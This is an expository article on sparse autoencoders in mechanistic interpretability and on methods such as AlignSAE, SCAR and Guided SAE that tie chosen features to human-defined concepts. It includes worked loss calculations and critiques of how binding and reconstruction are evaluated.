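# Aligning sparse autoencoder features to human-defined concepts, and what it does to interpretability claims

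## Sparse autoencoders and why their features often miss human concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each number will stand for something a person can name, such as a city, a grammatical role or a sentiment. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have applied SAEs to language models, image models and models used in biology.

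Ordinary SAE training uses no labels to specify which concepts the features should represent, so the features may not match the concepts a particular user cares about. Since 2024, several groups have tried to close this gap by listing concepts in advance and using labelled data to tie chosen features to them. Judging what the labels add requires knowing what an SAE does without them.

### Activations and superposition

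A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries at each of 12 layers, so one token's activations at one layer form a vector, a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained this model on the biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person has six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The researchers wrote four question templates for each fact, so "Where was she born?" and "What is her birth city?" have the same answer. They then recorded the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model begins to answer. Those 768 numbers should encode which fact the question concerns. The six facts make a good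 test case because each question concerns exactly one of them and the researchers know every answer.

Large language models seldom devote one neuron, meaning one entry of the activation vector, to each concept. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation. They assumed that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions for all the properties present, each scaled by the property's strength. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that uses these extra directions can represent more properties than it has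 dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping property present.

Whether storing more properties than there are dimensions is worth the interference depends on how rare the properties are. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the interference that remains.

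These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can store two properties in directions at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions don't line up with the neurons' axes.

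### Encoding an activation and rebuilding it

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by giving each direction an entry of its own. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer vector *z*, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of *x*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

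$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here the *W*s are matrices and the *b*s are constant offsets, all of which training adjusts. ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in activation space, and one entry of the code sets how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt vector. An entry together with its direction is a feature. (Elhage and colleagues used the same word for the properties that the network itself represents; an SAE's features are at best estimates of those.)

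Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the code's entries multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero.

In a small worked example, a sparse autoencoder has three features for two-dimensional activations. The feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120° apart. The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1. The activation vector is (1.9, 0.2).

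- The encoder multiplies the vector by each direction and gets 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12.
- ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves the code (1.9, 0, 0).
- The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.9 and returns (1.9, 0).
- The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, for a loss of 0.23.

ReLU removed the two negative values, which were interference. But the scheme depends on few features being active at a time. If the activation vector is the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87), the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE has found the right two features but at half their true strength. If all three properties are present equally, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can distinguish this input from one with none of the properties.

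Real SAEs are far larger. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They replaced the penalty term with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so they could fix the number of active features directly. Even with this SAE, when they fed its rebuilt vectors back into GPT-4 in place of the originals, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would be expected to. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an SAE as providing an approximate decomposition, in which a small set of active features, out of a large pool, accounts for most of what the model's activations contain on a given token.

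### What the loss leaves out

Neither term of the loss uses concept labels such as "birth city". One term compares the activations with their reconstruction, and the other sums the values in the code. Two SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well with equally small codes therefore have the same loss, even if one's features match the six biographical facts and the other's match nothing anyone could name. Yang and colleagues conclude that an unsupervised SAE has no explicit incentive to align its features with human concepts.

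The loss can even favour features that split a concept. Suppose "Where was she born?" produces the activation vector (2, 0.5) and "What is her birth city?" produces (2, −0.5). A single "birth city" feature pointing along (1, 0) reconstructs both as (2, 0). With λ = 0.1 as before, its loss on each question is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. Two features, one pointing along each vector, reconstruct both questions exactly, with a loss of about 0.21 on each. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. An SAE with spare features can lower its loss by tracking differences in wording that a person would call irrelevant. This kind of splitting has its own literature, as does the related fault of absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate where a narrower one has taken over.

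In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide SAE that activates just one feature per input could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space. It would have an ideal loss but no structure worth studying, so a good loss is poor evidence of meaningful features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) makes the same point about the usual training measures, which help diagnose a training run but do not test whether features correspond to concepts.

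Expecting SAE features to match human concepts assumes that the properties a network represents are sparse, that sparse reconstruction will find them, and that people will recognise what it finds. The third assumption is independent of the first two. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a network's features as human-understandable properties but decided against it because a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. An SAE that recovered such a model's directions perfectly would still lack features for some concepts that chemists use. So when no feature matches a concept, the SAE may have failed to find something that the model represents, or the model may not represent that concept as a single direction.

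Training an SAE without labels moves its features towards human concepts, but only as a by-product and with no guarantee for any particular concept. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on matters such as sentiment and the language of a text, and for each task searched the whole SAE for the one feature that best predicted the answer. The scores improved as training went on. Gao and colleagues caution that the test presupposes which features are natural for a model to have. In image models, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared SAE features with sets of human-chosen concepts and found that trained SAEs partly recovered the concepts, while a random SAE did not recover them in any meaningful way.

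Whether a feature matches a concept also depends on what counts as a match. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes detection from separation. A feature detects a concept if it is active whenever the concept is present, even if it is also active on many other inputs. A set of features separates the concept only if all of them are active whenever the concept is present and at least one is inactive whenever it is absent. The separation error is the sum of missed cases and wrongly included ones. If detection alone counts as a match, one concept may match several features, and one feature may match several concepts.

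### How much of a concept list an SAE covers

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) counted how many concepts on each of five lists had a corresponding SAE feature. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. The training images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of the concept lists, Broden, covers basic visual attributes and objects, while the lists from two earlier projects, VLG-CBM and DECIDER, relate to ImageNet.

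| Concept list | Concepts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The counting relied on CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to score how well each concept name on a list fits each picture in a test set. The tool also records how strongly each SAE feature responds to the same pictures, then gives the feature the one name whose scores most resemble its responses. A concept counted as covered if at least one feature received its name, and the paper states no minimum for how close the resemblance had to be.

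Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that SAEs capture simple visual concepts well but struggle with broader vocabularies, including that of the images they were trained on. The lower rows support this, though the length of the list also affects the percentage covered. When the list of English words grows from 3,000 to 20,000, the same SAE covers three times as many words, but its percentage falls by more than half. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the SAE covers a smaller percentage of the 3,000-word list than of the longer VLG-CBM list. Common words presumably include many that no photograph depicts. Inactive features do not explain the low coverage either, since only 4 of the 65,536 features were dead, meaning they never responded to anything.

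The counting rule gives every feature a name, however poor its best match, but gives a concept no credit if a near-synonym fits slightly better at every feature. If the 65,536 features were named at random, the names would cover about 96% of the 20,000 words and practically all of the shorter lists. The real SAE covers less because many of its features share names. The 96.3% for Broden is therefore weak evidence that those concepts have good features. The low percentages are more informative, since an uncovered concept was not the best description of any feature.

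A larger SAE may not solve the problem. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* uses its own measure of coverage and found that coverage rose as the SAE grew, then levelled off.

### Starting from the list instead

Anyone who needs a particular set of concepts can specify it before training. This literature calls such a set, together with any relations stated among its concepts, an ontology. The ontology of Yang and colleagues has six concepts, each a relation between a person and a fact. The concepts have no hierarchy and are mutually exclusive, so the label for each question marks one as present and the other five as absent. This suits their questions, which each concern a single fact, but it would suit a biography less well, since one sentence can give both a birth date and a birth city.

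A hierarchy places broader concepts above narrower ones, such as "mathematics" above "algebra" and "geometry". A text about algebra is then labeled with both "algebra" and "mathematics", so labels cannot be exclusive across levels. Even the six facts have structure that a flat list omits. Birth date and birth city both concern a birth, birth city and work city are both places, and Yang and colleagues observe that employer and work city are correlated.

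Before researchers used labels with SAEs, they had other methods for working with chosen concepts, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, for instance whether a question concerns a birth city. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information can be read from the activations, but, as Shi and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model uses it.

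Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, to change its output. With an SAE, the researcher raises or lowers one feature's value, and the decoder converts this into a change in the activations. The direction can also come from a probe or another source.

A concept bottleneck model is a network that predicts a fixed set of human concepts at an intermediate stage and computes its final output from those predictions. It includes every concept on the list by design, but it cannot discover new ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with SAEs, whose concepts emerge during training, so researchers need not know in advance which ones will be useful.

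Peng and colleagues argue from a contrast in results. SAEs have done worse than simple methods at tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting it in a text or steering a model towards it, but have succeeded at discovering concepts that weren't specified in advance. On that view, a mismatch between SAE features and a predefined list of concepts is less a defect than a tradeoff of using a method that is good at discovery. An SAE trained on labels from such a list has to compete with probes and plain prompting, which already work well for known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAE results on known concepts have been improving.

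Alignment, for SAE features, means training that makes chosen features respond to chosen concepts. This is unrelated to the better-known sense of making an AI system's goals safe. It is easier to confuse with the sense used in *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2026), which also concerns SAEs. *SPARC* describes its method as "concept-aligned", but the method is meant to match features across models and across kinds of data, so that the same feature is active for the same concept in, say, CLIP and the vision model DINO. It does this by forcing all the inputs to activate the same entries of a shared code and by training the SAE to rebuild one model's activations from another's. Neither step requires a list of human concepts.

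## Binding a concept to a reserved feature

AlignSAE reserves one SAE feature, called a concept slot, for each concept on a list and uses labelled examples to train that feature to respond to its concept. The other features, called free features, receive no concept labels. Yang and colleagues released the method in December 2025 and later published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They give a formula for every loss term and knew the correct slot for every question, so their experiment is useful for examining how labels shape a feature and how much the result depends on the choice of test.

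### Training GPT-2 on invented people

The 1,000 people are random combinations of names and attributes. Their birth cities come from a list of 8, their universities from a list of 341, their majors from 101 fields and their employers from 327 companies, each listed with its headquarters city. Yang and colleagues generated five versions of each person's biography from templates.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the biographies token by token and to answer questions about them. For the questions, only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. The researchers then froze the model so that SAE training would not change its weights.

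For birth city, the four question templates are "What is [name]'s birth city?", "Where was [name] born?", "Can you tell me the birth city of [name]?" and "In what city was [name] born?" The researchers trained the SAE on the first two templates for each fact and kept the other two for testing. This gives 12,000 training questions (2 templates × 6 facts × 1,000 people), and each supplies one activation vector. All 1,000 people appear in both sets, so the test uses new wording but no new people.

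### Dividing the code

The encoder works as in an ordinary SAE, but the code has two parts:

$$z = (\,\underbrace{s_1, \dots, s_6}_{\text{concept slots}},\ \underbrace{f_1, \dots, f_K}_{\text{free features}}\,).$$

For the biographies, *K* is 10,000. For a harder task with 20 concepts, in which each answer takes two steps, it is 100,000.

Like a free feature, a slot has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it is active, and a column in the decoder matrix, which is its direction. Adding a concept requires another row and column. The free features are there to represent everything else in the activations, such as differences in phrasing, so the slots don't have to.

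The SAEs have a great many free features for so little data. The biography SAE has 10,006 features and 12,000 training vectors. The two-step task has 4,000 training questions with two vectors each, so its SAE has about 12 times as many features as training vectors. An SAE of that size could nearly give each training vector its own feature, so a low reconstruction error on the training questions would be weak evidence that the free features mean anything.

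### Reconstruction and sparsity

With labels in use, the loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}.$$

Yang and colleagues did not search extensively for the best weights. The formulas below follow the paper's appendix, which is more specific than the main text and differs from it in places. Each formula is for a single question, and training averages the values over a batch of 64.

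The two terms from ordinary SAE training are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{i=1}^{768}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|f_j|.$$

In this form, the sparsity term excludes the slots and averages over the free features. The version in the main text sums over the whole code instead, which makes the penalty on each free feature 10,000 times as strong at the same weight. Anyone reproducing the SAE would have to determine which version was used, because the choice affects how many features are active at once.

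### The alignment term, worked by hand

The alignment term is the one that uses the concept labels. It treats the six slots as a classifier that must choose one of six answers. A function called softmax turns the slots' activations into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct concept *r*:

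$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_r}}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} e^{s_k}}.$$

Suppose the question is "Where was she born?", so the label is "birth city", and partway through training the slots have the activations below. (The numbers are invented.)

| Slot | Activation | Exponential | Probability | Effect on the loss of raising the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.099 | +0.099 |
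| **Birth city** | **3.0** | **20.09** | **0.732** | **−0.268** |
| University | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | +0.036 |
| Major | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | +0.036 |
| Employer | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | +0.036 |
| Work city | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.060 | +0.060 |

The exponentials add up to 27.45. The correct slot's probability is 20.09 / 27.45 = 0.732, and the loss is −log 0.732 = 0.31. The last column gives the change in the loss per unit of activation. This equals the slot's probability, minus one for the correct slot. Training therefore raises the birth city slot's activation and lowers the others, especially the birth date slot's, which is the highest of them. The three slots at zero cannot go lower.

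If training brings all five rivals to zero, the loss still depends on how active the correct slot is. It is 0.22 at an activation of 3 and 0.03 at 5. It never reaches zero, and a higher activation always lowers it further. A slot's activation therefore partly reflects this loss term, and the concept need not be more strongly present in GPT-2 at an activation of 5 than at 3.

The alignment term depends only on the code, so it adjusts only the encoder. The two remaining terms also adjust only the encoder, apart from the value head's own weights. Only reconstruction error trains the slot's column of the decoder. The labels therefore determine when the birth city slot is active, and its direction is whatever best helps to rebuild the activations when it is. Yang and colleagues later add this direction to the model's activations to test whether a slot can change an answer.

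### Separating slots from free features

Nothing so far prevents free features from also tracking birth city. The orthogonality term is meant to discourage this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{r=1}^{6}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \operatorname{cov}(s_r, f_j)^2.$$

The covariance of two features is positive if they tend to be high on the same questions and zero if they have no linear relationship. Suppose a batch has four questions, the first two about birth city, and the birth city slot's activations are (3, 3, 0, 0). A free feature with activations (2, 2, 0, 0) duplicates the slot. Their covariance is 1.5, which adds 0.01 × 1.5² = 0.0225 to the loss. A free feature with activations (2, 0, 2, 0), which might track a difference in phrasing, has zero covariance with the slot and adds nothing.

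This formula can give a much lower loss even when the free feature keeps as much information about birth city as before. If the duplicate feature's activations shrink to (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), its contribution to the loss falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the decoder can keep the rebuilt vector the same by lengthening that feature's direction tenfold. The main text of the paper uses correlation instead of covariance. Correlation divides out the size of the activations, so shrinking a feature would not lower it. Even a correlation of zero would rule out only a linear relationship between the slot and the feature.

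### Predicting the answer from one number

The last term concerns the answer itself. Each concept has its own value head, a small network that receives one number, the activation of that concept's slot, and outputs a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. For a birth city question, only the birth city head is used in training, and its loss is the cross-entropy for the first token of the correct answer:

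$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = -\log p_r(t \mid s_r),$$

where *t* is that token and *p<sub>r</sub>* is the probability that concept *r*'s head gives it. Yang and colleagues included this term so that a slot would help to predict the answer as well as signal which fact the question concerns. (The main text has a single head that receives all the slots.)

The head's only input is one number, the slot's activation. It can favour "Chicago" for one person and "Houston" for another only if the birth city slot activates differently for the two, so this term rewards a slot for encoding information beyond its label. Yang and colleagues use the heads only in training and as a diagnostic, and remove them when they test the slots' effect on the model.

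### Training in two phases

Yang and colleagues train the SAE in two phases. For the first 50 passes through the data, they train an ordinary SAE without labels. (The main text includes the sparsity term in this phase, but an appendix lists only reconstruction.) They then train for 100 more passes on the full loss, with all five terms. They compare this sequence to language model training, where general pre-training comes before more targeted post-training.

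They say they use this order because training on the full loss from scratch can make binding, the match between a concept and its slot, unstable. Their comparison gives this little support, since binding stayed almost the same when they skipped the unsupervised phase. Skipping it did worsen reconstruction and sparsity, and it made the free features much more redundant. The redundancy score, which sums the squared covariances between pairs of free features, rose from 4.76 to 157.80.

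The loss formulas suggest why. The alignment term can train a slot's encoder row like any other classifier, regardless of the state of the other features. The free features have no labels to guide them, and they seem to benefit from a period in which reconstruction is the main or only goal. The unsupervised phase is therefore worth having for the free features, even if the slots would bind without it.

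### How often the right slot is the most active

The main measure of binding is diagonal accuracy. For each concept, Yang and colleagues calculate the share of its questions on which its own slot is the most active slot, then average these shares over the concepts. If the birth city slot were the most active on 90% of birth city questions, and each of the other five slots were the most active on all of its own questions, diagonal accuracy would be (0.9 + 5) / 6 = 0.983. Choosing slots at random would give about 0.167.

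They trained a separate SAE at each of GPT-2's 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11). Binding was best around layer 6. The table compares layer 6 with layer 0 and includes a larger test with 91 concepts.

| | Six facts, layer 0 | Six facts, layer 6 | 91 relations, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| Diagonal accuracy | 0.238 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Right slot, training questions | 0.232 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
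| Right slot, unseen questions | about 0.16 | 0.912 | 0.757 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0000653 | 0.0742 | 0.083 |

At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active on every training question and 91.2% of the time on unseen templates. There is some doubt about what the 91.2% measures, because an earlier version of the paper gives the same figure as the value heads' accuracy in predicting answers.

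Diagonal accuracy compares the slots only with one another. It would be just as high if a thousand free features also responded to birth city, so it doesn't measure fragmentation, the spreading of one concept over several features. It also ignores the size of the winning slot's lead over the other slots.

The alignment term makes the slots very similar to a linear probe, so perfect binding is less surprising. A standard probe for six classes also computes six linear scores and trains them with softmax and cross-entropy. AlignSAE adds only a ReLU. For the two-step task, Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe to predict the relation from GPT-2's activations, and both the probe and the slots were right about 100% of the time. High binding therefore establishes no more than a successful probe would. Unlike a probe's outputs, though, the slots are part of a code that also reconstructs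 the activations.

### Questions that name their own concept

The templates make the classification even easier. "What is her birth city?" contains the name of the concept, and most of the other templates nearly do. Yang and colleagues chose held-out templates with different key words, such as "alma mater" in place of "university", to reduce the overlap with the training questions. But 11 of the 12 held-out templates still share a telling word or word stem with the training templates for the same fact. The exception is "What is [name]'s alma mater?" For example, "On what date was [name] born?" combines "date" from one training template with "born" from another. A slot that responded to a few key words could do well on this test without representing anything more abstract.

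The researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new paraphrases, but left them out because many were too indirect for GPT-2. These harder questions would have better tested whether a slot responds to a question's meaning or its vocabulary.

The wording may also provide a simpler explanation for the low score at layer 0, which Yang and colleagues attribute to early layers lacking the abstraction that clean binding needs. They record activations at the last token, and all 24 templates end in a question mark. At layer 0, the activations at that position may still represent little besides the question mark, because the model has had few steps to move information there from earlier words. The binding score would then rise with depth as information about "birth" and "city" reaches the final position, even if the model never formed a more abstract concept. Training slots on layer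 0 activations averaged over the whole question would help separate the two explanations.

GPT-2 had also learned from text built from exactly these six attributes. Fine-tuning used up to about 7.7 million examples (80,000 steps of 96), all drawn from 1,000 people's biographies and questions about them. To answer correctly, the model had to identify which of the six attributes a question was about, and no question was about anything else. The concept list therefore matched the model's task perfectly before SAE training began. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model trained on ordinary text. The biography experiment shows that slots can bind in a very favourable case, but it offers little guidance on concepts the model had no particular reason to separate from others.

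### Comparing reconstruction errors across layers

The reconstruction error at layer 6 is about 1,100 times that at layer 0. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher error in the middle layers to enforcing an interpretable slot structure. The figures cannot support that conclusion because they are squared errors on raw activations, which can differ greatly in size between layers.

If every activation at a layer doubled, an SAE whose outputs also doubled would be exactly as good, but its squared error would quadruple. By the same arithmetic, if layer 6 activations were about 34 times as large as those at layer 0, that would account for the whole difference.

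The usual remedy is to divide the error by the variance of the activations, which measures how much they vary from one input to another. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, which describes a set of SAEs trained on the same size of GPT-2, uses this ratio to calculate the proportion of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}.$$

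Suppose the variance per entry were 0.001 at layer 0 and 10 at layer 6. The SAE at layer 0 would then leave 6.5% of the variance unexplained, while the SAE at layer 6 would leave only 0.7%, so the layer with the larger raw error would have the better reconstruction. These variances are invented, and the real ones might give the opposite ranking.

Even a corrected comparison between layers would not isolate how much binding worsens reconstruction, since some layers may be harder to reconstruct than others with or without slots. It would be better to train two SAEs on the same layer for the same number of passes, one with the labels and one without.

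### From six concepts to 91

Yang and colleagues also tested whether binding works with a longer list of relations, using FB15K, a standard collection of facts from the online database Freebase. They used 91 relations, such as a film's genre, a country's capital and a disease's risk factors. For each relation they sampled up to 90 subjects, and a GPT model generated the templates for questions and biographies. The SAE had 91 slots and was otherwise unchanged.

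Diagonal accuracy was 95.6%, against a chance level of about 1.1%. Yang and colleagues point to two relations with noticeably lower scores and very few examples: the countries within a continent, with 4 subjects, and the artists a broadcaster features, with 6. Diagonal accuracy counts all 91 relations equally, so complete failure on these two would lower it by 2/91, or 2.2 percentage points. At least half of the 4.4-point shortfall therefore comes from other relations.

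On questions outside the training distribution, the right slot was the most active 75.7% of the time. This is far above chance, but another concept's slot was the most active for about one question in four. The drop from the training questions is 23 points, compared with about 9 for the biographies. The longer list may not be the only reason for the larger drop, since this test used unseen subjects as well as unseen templates, while the biography test reused the same people. The 75.7% figure is more relevant than the training figure for a user who wants to identify which concept a model is handling, because the user will have new inputs.

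Some errors may come from the list itself. Its separate entries for a person's places of birth, death and burial are easy to tell apart in a question, but it also has two entries that link an Olympic Games to its sports, inherited from different parts of Freebase. The labels assign each question to one of the two slots and treat the other as wrong. An SAE could match these labels only by picking up on incidental differences in the wording or the subjects.

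### One concept at a time

The softmax assumes exactly one concept per input, which already fits the Olympic entries poorly. Suppose someone asks "When and where was she born?" and the SAE appropriately activates both birth date and birth city at 5 and leaves the other slots at zero. The softmax then gives each of the two slots a probability of 0.49. Whichever of the two is the label, the loss is 0.71, compared with 0.03 if only the labelled slot were active. Training on such questions would lower the activation of a slot that should be active.

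Inputs with none of the concepts are a problem too. If all six slots are at zero, softmax gives each a probability of one sixth. Every training question has a label, so the SAE is never trained on an example where all the slots should be inactive. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the slots to stay inactive on a sentence about the weather. If they did activate, diagonal accuracy wouldn't show it, because it is calculated only on questions that have a correct slot.

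Each question in the two-step task involves two of 20 relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model must output the mentor's name and then the classmate's. The label is "mentor" at the first name and "classmate" at the second, so each activation vector still has a single label, as the method assumes. Binding was 100% at both steps. This works because the answer follows a known sequence with one relation at each position, which is seldom true of ordinary text.

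*TaxoSAE* (2026) keeps AlignSAE's two training phases but adapts the method to hierarchies of concepts. It trains several SAEs together and sums their losses over the levels of the hierarchy. Each training question needs a label only for its most specific concept. The slot for a broader concept is trained to be active whenever one of the concepts beneath it is, so a question about algebra could activate both "algebra" and "mathematics". Slots on different levels can therefore be active at once, but birth date and birth city would be on the same level, and any method that applies a softmax across that level would still force a choice between them.

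## Other ways of building a concept set into a sparse autoencoder

AlignSAE's softmax makes the slots compete, so the method suits inputs that contain exactly one concept from the list. Several other groups have built concepts into SAEs without that restriction. Their methods also differ in who supplies the labels and which weights the labels are used to train. A few change the language or image model itself, so the concept's position in the model is a result of training rather than a description added afterwards.

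### A separate label for each slot

About a year before AlignSAE, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tied one SAE feature to one concept in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They kept the reconstruction error and added a cross-entropy term for a yes-or-no label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\big[\,y\log\sigma(h_0) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(h_0))\,\big].$$

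Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the encoder's raw output for the reserved feature, *y* is the label, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label can also be a fraction. For toxicity, the researchers used scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. If a text scores 0.7, the loss is lowest when σ(*h*<sub>0</sub>) is also 0.7. Other labels came from annotators' votes on the safety of texts in the Aegis dataset, and from lines of Shakespeare paired with modern versions.

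SCAR leaves Llama's weights frozen but replaces the output of one feed-forward layer with the SAE's output, so later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction errors even when nobody is steering. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* (Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends SCAR to eight slots, for toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. It leaves open how many concepts one SAE can hold before performance suffers.

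The SCAR group's own successor is Guided SAE, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, designed for any number of slots. With *m* slots whose activations are *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>m</sub>, the conditioning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\,y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big].$$

By default, this term and the reconstruction error have equal weight. The error is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the activation vector, which puts it on a similar scale to this term.

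Separate labels remove both difficulties that the softmax caused. Suppose six slots for the biographical facts were trained with this loss. For the question "When and where was she born?", the loss is only 0.05 if the birth date and birth city slots are at 0.95 and the other four are at 0.05. The loss is also 0.05 for a sentence about the weather if all six slots are at 0.05. Training can therefore keep two slots active at once, or none, if the training data include such cases.

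Guided SAE's code has 24,576 features, six times the width of Llama's activations. A TopK rule keeps 2,048 of them, which is half that width, so the code is not very sparse. The published formula applies the sigmoid after TopK. If TopK sets the discarded entries to zero first, the sigmoid turns them into 0.5 and the code is no longer sparse. Härle and colleagues describe a code in which 0 means that a concept is absent, so their software presumably zeroes the discarded entries after the sigmoid. SCAR avoids the problem for its slot by computing the conditioning loss on the raw output.

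The researchers tested three kinds of concept. For toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of scored texts, and counted texts scoring above 0.5 as toxic. For writing style, they again used Shakespeare and modern English. For private information, they used a dataset that covers 24 kinds, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and has a label for each word.

Toxicity and style are labelled only for whole texts, but the SAE processes one token at a time, so every token in a toxic text counts as toxic, including "the" and "and". Härle and colleagues argue that the effect on unrelated tokens averages out over a large training set. But if half the training texts are toxic and a token's activation holds no information about toxicity, the loss is lowest when the slot is at 0.5. A middling value can therefore mean that the activation holds no information about toxicity, rather than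 that the word is mildly toxic. And because a language model's activations carry information forward from earlier tokens, a high value on a harmless word can reflect an earlier insult.

To steer the model, the researchers take the slot's decoder column, rescale it to the length of the current activation vector, multiply it by a chosen strength (usually between −1 and 1) and add it to the activations. The SAE's reconstruction never replaces the model's activations, so reconstruction errors do not reach later layers. When the researchers steer several concepts at once, they also weight each column based on its slot's activation. To reduce a concept, they use the activation itself as the weight, so a text with little toxicity gets only a small correction. To increase a concept, they use one minus the activation.

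Guided SAE can also add slots to an already trained SAE. These slots isolated their concepts better than slots trained with labels from the start, according to the group's own measure, but reconstruction was worse. For toxicity and style, the difference was small. A score for how well Llama still predicts text from the rebuilt activations, where 1 is best, was about 0.98 instead of 0.99. For the 24 privacy labels, it was 0.90 instead of 0.99, and the squared error was four times as high. The larger number of slots may be the reason, but the privacy texts are also of a different kind.

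Unlike AlignSAE, Guided SAE has no loss term that discourages free features from tracking a labelled concept. Härle and colleagues also noticed some activity in the slots of neighbouring concepts, and they suggest adding a penalty on correlated features in future work.

### Adding slots only for missing concepts

Giving every listed concept a slot is wasteful if ordinary training has already produced features for many of them. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore start from the trained SAE on CLIP's image encoder whose coverage of concept lists they had measured. They call the result a concept bottleneck SAE.

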